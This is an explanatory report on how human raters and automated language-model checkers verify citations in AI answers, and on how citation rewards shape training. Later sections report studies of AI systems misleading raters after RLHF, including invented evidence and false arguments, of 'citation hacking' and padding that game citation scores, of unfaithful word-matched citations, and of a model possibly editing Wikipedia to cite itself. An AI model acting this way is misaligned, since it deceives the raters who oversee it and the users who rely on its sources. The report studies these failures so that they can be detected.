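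An experiment could distinguish improvement from anchoring by showing raters a randomly chosen label, sometimes wrong, for the same pairs. If raters followed wrong labels far more often than they made the same mistakes without labels, anchoring would be the explanation. There is reason to expect some anchoring, since people in a study by Si and colleagues followed ChatGPT's wrong explanations 65% of the time.

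The raters' mistakes suggest that highlighting relevant text would be a better way to help them. Thakur and colleagues found that raters missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of passages that were usually only 500 to 1,000 characters long. One rater chose "no support" for a sentence stating that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, even though the passage gave both ages. Highlighting the ages would have helped the rater find the evidence without suggesting a verdict. Raters could also record their own verdict before seeing the model's, which would preserve an independent judgment and show how often the model's verdict changed it.

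### Language models as citation checkers

Recent studies of automated citation checkers don't give a single error rate because they test different tasks against different answer keys. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for five kinds of citation judgment and compared its judgments with people's. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight language models on 624 pairs of claims and citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) and *GhostCite* (2026) addressed the simpler question of whether a cited work exists.

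| Study | What the checker judged | Answer key | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues | Full, partial or no support | Raters working from scratch | Different label in 44% of cases |
| *Verified Misguidance* | Five kinds of citation judgment | Majority of three people | Kappa from 0.79 to 0.88 |
| *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* | Whether the source supports the claim | Six language models | No statistically clear difference between eight models |
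| *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* | Whether the cited work exists | Labels by the author | 4% errors on 50 citations, 28% in a weighted sample |
| *GhostCite* | Whether a reference is valid | 50 valid and 50 invalid references | 62% errors on average across 13 models |

The result for gpt-4o-mini is the most encouraging comparison with people. If each judgment had two equally common labels, those kappas would mean that the model differed from the majority in about 6% to 11% of cases, but the figures would change with more labels or an uneven mix. But agreement may have been so much higher than in the TREC evaluation partly because the majority of three people is a more stable reference than a single rater. The two evaluations also involved different judgments.

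The comparison of eight models suggests that checking support may not require an expensive model, but it can't establish this. Six language models produced the answer key, so a model would lose points for correctly identifying an error that all six had missed. Their answers differed on 115 decisions about support. The lack of a statistically clear difference also doesn't show that the models being compared are equally good.

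Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If three checkers are each wrong 20% of the time, their majority is wrong only about 10% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but still 20% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. The TREC results suggest that models share tendencies. When Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, judged the disputed pairs from the scratch condition, its kappa with GPT-4o was 0.60, compared with 0.29 for the third person.

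*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) makes a related objection to majority votes. Models use different thresholds for deciding whether a claim is supported, and averaging those thresholds doesn't guarantee a correct one. The paper proposes comparing the checker with trusted labels and putting a limit on its remaining error. A team therefore still needs some careful human checks, even if a model does most of the checking.

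Automated checks of whether a cited work exists vary widely in accuracy, though this should be easier to check than whether the work supports the claim. In *GhostCite*, the models could search online but averaged 38% accuracy, worse than guessing. The only model above 50% recognised every invalid reference but also rejected 88% of the valid ones. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, accuracy on 50 citations rose from 46% to 96% when a language model reviewed the verdicts of a stricter automated verifier. When the model overruled the verifier and accepted a citation as real, it was right in 43 of 45 cases.

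The 96% figure comes from only 50 citations, so the true figure could be as low as about 87%. In the sample weighted to reflect the study's design, accuracy was 72%, and the checker identified only 78% of the fabricated citations. One person supplied all the human labels. A citation that passes this test still needs further checking, because a real work can fail to support the claim, as in the Webb example.

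### An automated first check

An imperfect automated checker can still save time if raters check only the citations it rejects. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 citations, 200 are bad. A lenient checker rejects 140 of these and 40 good ones, so raters have 180 citations to check instead of 1,000. If they judge all 180 correctly, they restore the 40 good citations, but 60 bad ones remain among the 820 that the checker approved.

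A stricter checker might catch 180 bad citations and wrongly reject 160 good ones. Raters would then have 340 to check, but only 20 bad citations would go unchecked. Rejecting too many citations is better here than rejecting too few, because raters see only the rejected citations and can correct any wrong rejections. AutoAIS and GPT-4o tend to approve weak support, which is therefore a serious disadvantage.

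The team should also have raters check a random sample of the approved citations. With the lenient checker, a sample of 100 would include about seven bad ones, enough to show that many others remain. If the team mixes the sample with the rejected citations and hides the checker's verdicts, raters can't assume that every citation they see is bad. Raters would check 280 citations in total instead of 1,000. At 30 seconds each, based on 2.5 minutes for five citations, that would take about 2.3 hours instead of 8.3.

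## Which wrong answers pass a source check?

A source check compares a claim with the cited page, so a rater can do it perfectly and still approve an answer that is false, one-sided or missing something important. The rater may also reject a true answer. Better training for raters won't remove these errors. Fixing each one requires adding a step to the protocol, such as rating the source's reliability or searching for evidence against the claim.

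### False claims with matching sources

Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Raters judged the same answers in two tasks. In the first, they saw each answer with its quote and decided whether the answer was supported and plausible. In the second, they saw the answer without the quote, next to correct and incorrect answers from the dataset, and decided whether it was true.

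Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers supported and plausible, but only 22.4% true. So at least 36.9% of the answers were false but passed the source check, which is at least 62% of those that passed. Quoting evidence only slightly increased the share of answers that were both true and informative on this test, from 21.2% for the underlying model without quotes to 22.2% for GopherCite.

GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted a page with the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers supported and plausible, although their comments suggest they knew such claims weren't true.

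A stricter reading would have caught both. A rater applying Rashkin and colleagues' test should not affirm "According to this page, drinking Red Bull gives you wings", because the page presents that claim as an advertising slogan. So the gap between 59.3% and 22.4% probably overstates what a careful check would let through. But a strict reading would still pass an answer that cites a blog repeating Bard's error about the Webb telescope, because the blog plainly asserts the false claim.

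GopherCite's format, which required a quote to support each answer, also made true answers harder to give. If no page states that Red Bull can't make wings grow, the model has nothing to quote for the true answer. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, GopherCite correctly answered "all of it", because it could quote an article debunking the 10% myth. A requirement to cite works better for misconceptions that a published source has refuted.

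### Ratings of source reliability

Raters can catch a false claim taken from an unreliable blog if they judge whether the source is reliable as well as whether it supports the claim. WebGPT's raters did this, and its best model gave true answers to 75% of TruthfulQA's questions and true, informative answers to 54%. Nakano and colleagues think WebGPT repeated fewer misconceptions than GPT-3 because Bing filtered the search results and the instructions favoured reliable sources. The comparison with GopherCite's 22.2% suggests that judging reliability helps, but the two systems also differed in their models, search engines and use of quotes.

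The trustworthiness ratings could influence WebGPT only through the raters' overall preferences, since the team trained on nothing else. Nakano and colleagues found that the model "did not seem to take on much of this nuance" and still sometimes quoted highly unreliable pages. When asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, it answered that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought". The team suspects that the training questions, nearly all from ELI5, did not prepare the model for questions like this. They suggest training on deliberately misleading questions and paying close attention to how raters judge sources.

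Menick and colleagues consider a list of approved websites unworkable, although it would be simpler. Even Wikipedia contains errors, and no list would cover every claim of interest.

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rates cited pages on eight scales from 1 to 5. Three cover the content: relevance, factual accuracy and neutrality. The others cover freshness, the accountability of the owner and author, the reputation of the site, and the clarity of the layout. A language model scored 3,996 sources that 12 systems returned for 100 questions. The table shows five of the systems, including three search tools that return links instead of written answers.

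| System | Relevance | Factual accuracy | Site reputation | Weighted total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.92 | 4.77 | 4.74 | 89.1 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 4.33 | 4.51 | 4.33 | 83.4 |
| Gensee (search tool) | 4.44 | 4.43 | 4.10 | 81.8 |
| Google Search | 3.95 | 4.22 | 4.23 | 79.9 |
| Tavily (search tool) | 3.55 | 4.07 | 4.16 | 78.3 |

Gensee's sources were more relevant than GPT-5's but came from less reputable sites. A single "good source" rating would hide this difference. The weighted total has a similar problem because it includes advertising and layout, which affect how easy a page is to check but not whether its claims are true.

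The scores warrant some caution. Two graduate students graded only 45 pages by hand, and the team used the same pages to choose examples for the language model and to measure its errors. The model's scores differed from the students' on average by 0.37 points for factual accuracy and 0.91 for freshness. The paper's corresponding author is also affiliated with Gensee, whose tool ranked third.

Better sources don't guarantee better answers. On 20 questions that required combining facts, GPT-5 had the best sources and the most correct answers among nine systems. GPT-4o had the third-best sources but the fewest correct answers. Twenty questions are too few to establish how closely source quality and correctness are related.

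Factual accuracy is the most useful of the eight scales for a rating project, but also one of the most demanding to apply. A page gets the top score if it backs its claims with primary sources, and a middling score if its claims are plausible but have no evidence. The rater therefore has to check the source's own sources, at least for important claims.

Models could also create their own reliable-looking sources. Nakano and colleagues point out that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia and then cite the page. If a model happened to do this, reinforcement learning would probably make it do so more often. They judged the risk from WebGPT to be very low because it could only send searches and follow links. For a model with fuller access, a protocol could require raters to accept only versions of a page that existed before the model started work.

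### One-sided evidence

Even reliable sources can mislead if the model picks only the ones that agree with its answer. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure encourages this, because it rewards references that raters find convincing even if they don't represent the evidence fairly. The incentive works like this:

1. While browsing, the model finds pages that point to different conclusions.
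2. It chooses which passages to quote. Raters see these passages but not the pages it ignored.
3. An answer with a clear conclusion and matching quotes looks well supported. An answer that reports mixed evidence is less definite, so raters may find it less useful.
4. The reward model learns to give the one-sided answer a higher score.
5. Best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning makes such answers more common.

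The model doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. Suppose that ten equally good studies have tested whether a supplement improves sleep, and only three found a benefit. Each draft quotes two of the studies at random and reports their results accurately. The chance that both found a benefit is 3/10 × 2/9, or about 7%. If the reward model prefers these drafts to all others, selection quickly makes them the norm:

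| Drafts to choose from | Chance that the selected answer quotes only positive studies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 4 | 24% |
| 16 | 67% |
| 64 | 99% |

Every citation in the selected answer would pass a source check, although most of the evidence points the other way.

Nakano and colleagues saw what they call early signs of the problem in WebGPT, which usually accepted the assumptions in a question. In a small experiment, they wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each of 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions. For the moon landing, the neutral question was when it happened, and the affirming one was why the government faked it. WebGPT tended to give inaccurate answers more often when the question was affirming.

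This is weak evidence that raters' rewards cause selective quoting. The sample was small, the models refuted the false beliefs more often than they affirmed them, and the question's wording had no clear effect. The researchers also didn't compare the models with versions without a reward model, or assess whether the quotes fairly represented the available evidence.

Another of their tests shows that one-sidedness can have other causes. They collected 64 answers to "What does a wedding look like?" from a version of WebGPT trained only to imitate people. Twenty contained "America" or "American", and only four focused on another named culture. A reward model can't have caused this skew, though it could reinforce it. A rater checking one of these answers against its sources would probably find nothing wrong.

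Nakano and colleagues and Menick and colleagues both suggest debate as a remedy, with one model presenting evidence for a claim and another looking for evidence against it, so the rater no longer depends on one model's selection of evidence. Neither team tested this. In a simpler version, the rater would run one search for contrary evidence on each important claim. For the claim that Webb took the first direct image of an exoplanet, a search for earlier images would find the Very Large Telescope's 2004 image. This would expose the false claim even if the answer cited a blog that supported it.

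Si and colleagues tested whether people judge claims more accurately when ChatGPT explains both sides rather than giving a single explanation. Showing both sides raised accuracy when the single explanation was wrong but lowered it when the single explanation was right. At the accuracy rates in that experiment, showing both sides helps overall only if the single explanation is wrong more than 40% of the time. The experiment was limited by its small groups, and ChatGPT wrote both sides, so real contrary sources might work better. But the results are a reason to use contrary evidence mainly for claims that are important or likely to be wrong.

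An answer to a disputed question can be one-sided even if none of its claims are false. Jin and colleagues also measured whether systems acknowledged that a question was disputed. GPT-5 had the best sources but scored only 0.38 on this measure, while Gemini-3-Flash scored 0.72 with lower-rated sources. So raters need to judge separately whether an answer presents one view as settled.

### Quotes without context

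A model can quote a page exactly and still misrepresent it, for example by quoting only the headline of Kelvey's article about Webb. Raters who see only the quote, as GopherCite's did, can't catch this.

Sometimes the missing context is in the quote itself. Asked whether microwaves destroy a huge amount of nutrients, GopherCite answered, "No. In fact, preparing food in a microwave might actually promote nutrient retention." The quoted passage says that microwaves "usually" don't destroy nutrients and may help retain them "in some cases". The answer includes "might" but omits both qualifications. Raters marked it supported and plausible, which is defensible, but a reader could draw a stronger conclusion than the source justifies.

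One remedy is to have raters look for words that limit a claim, such as "usually", "in mice" or "in some cases", and check that the answer keeps the ones that matter. Raters need the whole page for this, since a limitation may appear far from the quoted passage. Even that may not be enough. Menick and colleagues give the example of a study that seems convincing until the reader learns that several others failed to replicate it. Those failures may be described only in other papers, which the rater would have to find.

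### Omissions

A source check can't reveal that an answer leaves out something important, because a missing statement has no citation to check. The omission can even raise the usual scores. Suppose a medical answer contains ten statements, and its citations fully support nine of them. The tenth correctly warns of a dangerous drug interaction but cites the wrong page. The answer's citation recall is 90%. If the model deletes the warning, recall rises to 100%, although the answer is now more dangerous.

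To catch omissions, someone has to list what a good answer should contain before raters see the model's answer. For a question about a drug, the list might include the usual dose, main side effects and any dangerous interactions. Raters then check whether each point is present and whether its source supports it. Writing the list requires knowledge of the subject, but a team can reuse it for every answer to the same question.

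The list can have gaps too. A search for contrary evidence may reveal some of them, since someone who argues against an answer is likely to mention what it leaves out.

### Sources the model didn't use

A source can support a claim without having played any part in producing it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish a correct citation, which supports the claim, from a faithful one, which also influenced it. Their definition of a faithful citation has three conditions:

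- The model retrieved the document.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document had a causal effect on the statement.

In one example, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document stating exactly that. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have learned the answer in training and then searched for a document that agreed. The answer and citation are identical in both cases, so a rater can't tell which happened. A rater can detect the second case only if the model picks a bad match, such as a document that mentions Berlin's nightlife but not that the city is the capital.

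Wallat and colleagues looked for this behaviour in Command R+, a model Cohere built to answer from retrieved documents. They took short phrases from its cited answers, such as "Emperor penguin", and added them to the end of other documents without explanation. They then repeated the questions and counted how often the model cited the altered documents for those phrases.

| Document that received the phrase | Share cited |
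|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The results suggest that the model often chose citations by matching words. The 57% figure covers only documents that the researchers had altered, and only cases where the model repeated the original statement. It therefore doesn't show that 57% of the model's ordinary citations were unfaithful, although the paper's summary implies this. A relevant document with the right phrase at the end might also look like real evidence. The experiment tested one model, and the researchers call for tests of others.

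For a single claim, it may not matter much whether the model read the page before answering or found it afterward, because a reader can rely on a page that supports the claim either way. It matters more when a team treats good citations as evidence that a model reads its sources carefully. A model that answers from memory and then looks for pages that agree may overlook pages that contradict it, and may keep giving the same answer after the facts change.

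Developers can test whether a model relied on the document it cites by changing that document. If they replace "Berlin" with "Bonn", a model that relied on the document should change its answer or find other support. If the model still answers "Berlin" and cites the altered document, it didn't get the answer there. Raters looking at a finished answer can't run this test because it requires control over what the model reads.

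### True answers that fail the check

A source check can reject a true and useful answer because its citation is missing or poor. Menick and colleagues paired correct answers with different evidence, including sentences chosen automatically by two simple rules. Their test gives some idea of how much a check's outcome depends on the quote.

| Evidence shown with the correct answer | Answers that passed |
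|---|---|
| Paragraph chosen by the dataset's annotators | 83.5% |
| Sentence that best matched the question and answer by word frequency | 51.3% |
| First sentence of the right Wikipedia article | 19.1% |

If software had picked the best-matching sentence, raters would therefore have rejected nearly half of these correct answers. Even with the annotators' paragraph, about one in six failed. Raters are right to reject an answer that the evidence doesn't support, but a developer who treats every rejected answer as false will discard many true statements.

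Other claims are true but have no suitable source. Menick and colleagues' example is "less than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word 'foam'". Someone could confirm this by counting, but probably couldn't find a page that states it. Debate could help with negative claims, such as "no US president was ever an AI researcher". The claim would pass if an opponent searched for a counterexample and found none. Menick and colleagues think statistical claims need stronger methods.

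A rating form can reduce these errors by separating "the source contradicts this" from "there is no adequate source". Raters could then search for a better source, as LaMDA's did, before rejecting the claim. If they find one, the developer can correct the citation and keep the answer. Searching takes more time, so a team may want to do it only for claims central to the answer.

### Copying from sources

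The safest way for a model to pass a source check is to copy the source. In the 2023 audit of search engines, Liu and colleagues compared statements with the passages that raters had pasted as evidence. They used BLEU, which measures overlap in words and short phrases, and BERTScore, which uses a language model to estimate similarity of meaning.

| Search engine | BLEU | BERTScore | Accurate citations |
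|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 44.1 | 78.8 | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 30.0 | 72.9 | 72.0% |
| YouChat | 28.6 | 72.0 | 63.6% |
| Perplexity | 22.3 | 69.2 | 72.7% |
| Average | 31.3 | 73.2 | 74.5% |

Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.80 between similarity and citation accuracy, and suggest that the engines with more accurate citations got them largely by copying or paraphrasing more. Most of this correlation is due to Bing Chat. Among the other three engines, the correlation between BLEU and citation accuracy is about −0.4. With only four engines, two unrelated quantities would have a correlation of at least 0.80, positive or negative, about 20% of the time.

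The explanation is still plausible, because a copied sentence is almost certain to match its source. Copying can even be desirable, for example when an answer gives a legal definition or a drug dose. It becomes a problem when a model copies accurate sentences that don't answer the question, as Bing Chat did with biological evolution. A separate rating for relevance or usefulness can catch this.

### Training on approval of evidence

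If developers train a model to win approval, it may learn to make its wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) tested this with questions about long passages. The model chose one of two answers and argued for it. Raters saw the passage, the question and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one.

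The researchers trained the model with two different reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare models. Neither kind of training made the answers much more accurate, but both made raters more likely to approve wrong ones.

| | Rewards from judgments of similar arguments | Rewards from general preferences |
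|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved before training | 41.0% | 46.7% |
| Wrong answers approved after training | 65.1% | 70.2% |
| Raters' overall error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% |
| Raters' overall error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% |

Guessing would have given a 50% error rate, so raters did worse than chance after the first kind of training. Wen and colleagues found that the model had learned to pick favourable evidence, invent evidence and make consistent but false arguments.

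These raters had the source in front of them, so access to a source doesn't prevent the problem. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. The experiment shows what can happen when raters have too little time to check. Raters with time to read the passage, or with a short citation to check, might have done much better.

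The WebGPT and GopherCite protocols would have blocked some of these tactics. Their software accepted only quotes that appeared in the source, so the model could not have invented any. It could still have chosen real but misleading quotes, and raters who checked only those quotes would have missed the problem.

Researchers could test whether source checks prevent this kind of learning by training two copies of a model, one on ratings made with source checks and one on ratings made without them. Independent experts with no time limit would then judge both copies' answers. If the copy trained with source checks made fewer false claims, the checks would have helped. If only the match between its claims and citations improved, it might have learned to satisfy the check.

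### Rewards from automated citation checks

Developers can also train research systems on citation scores from a language model instead of human raters. Reinforcement learning can then teach a system to exploit any gap between the score and the quality of its evidence.

*DR Tulu* (2025) describes a citation reward for long answers. A language model compares each claim with the retrieved snippets it cites, and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. A claim with no citation gets 1 if the model classifies it as not needing one. Suppose an answer makes four claims that need sources, and two have full support while the other two have none. Its average recall is 50%. Adding four obvious statements that need no source would raise this to 75% without making the answer better supported.

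The reward also includes the share of citations that refer to a retrieved snippet. This discourages the model from inventing citations, but it doesn't test whether the snippets come from reliable pages or whether they omit important context.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) comes close to asking for copied text in its instructions for judging support, which describe full support as a case where "Statement and snippet parts are almost identical". A careful paraphrase that combines two facts could therefore score lower than a sentence copied from the page. The instructions are looser than Rashkin and colleagues' test because they require support for "most" of the information, not all of it.

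The reward in *DEEPRUBRIC* combines support with the structure of the citations:

citation reward = 0.6 × support score + 0.4 × structure score

An answer with perfectly structured citations that support none of its claims would still get 0.4 out of 1. This matters less if training compares drafts with each other and they all have equally good structure, since the 0.4 then gives none of them an advantage.

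Counting supporting citations creates another loophole, which *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls "citation hacking." The model cites every document it retrieved so that the necessary evidence will be among them. The paper's reward therefore penalizes irrelevant citations. A human rater faces the same problem with an answer that cites 20 pages for one claim, and may give up before finding that only one of them supports it.

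Wallat and colleagues describe a less obvious form of padding. A model was asked how long a character called Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. It answered "three months" and gave five citations, all attached to the words "novel" and "the choice" and none to the length of the coma. If a score averages over citations, easy ones like these can hide the main claim's lack of a citation. Scoring the main claim separately, in a reward or by a rater, could avoid this.

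*To Answer or to Abstain* also rewards correct answers directly, which a citation score alone can't do. To make the scores comparable, it measures each one in standard deviations from the average for the draft's group. It then gives citation coverage a weight of 3 and outcome (whether the answer is correct, wrong or withheld) a weight of 2. If other scores are equal, a draft that is one standard deviation above average on coverage and one below on outcome gets 3 − 2 = +1, so training would still favour it even if its answer were wrong.
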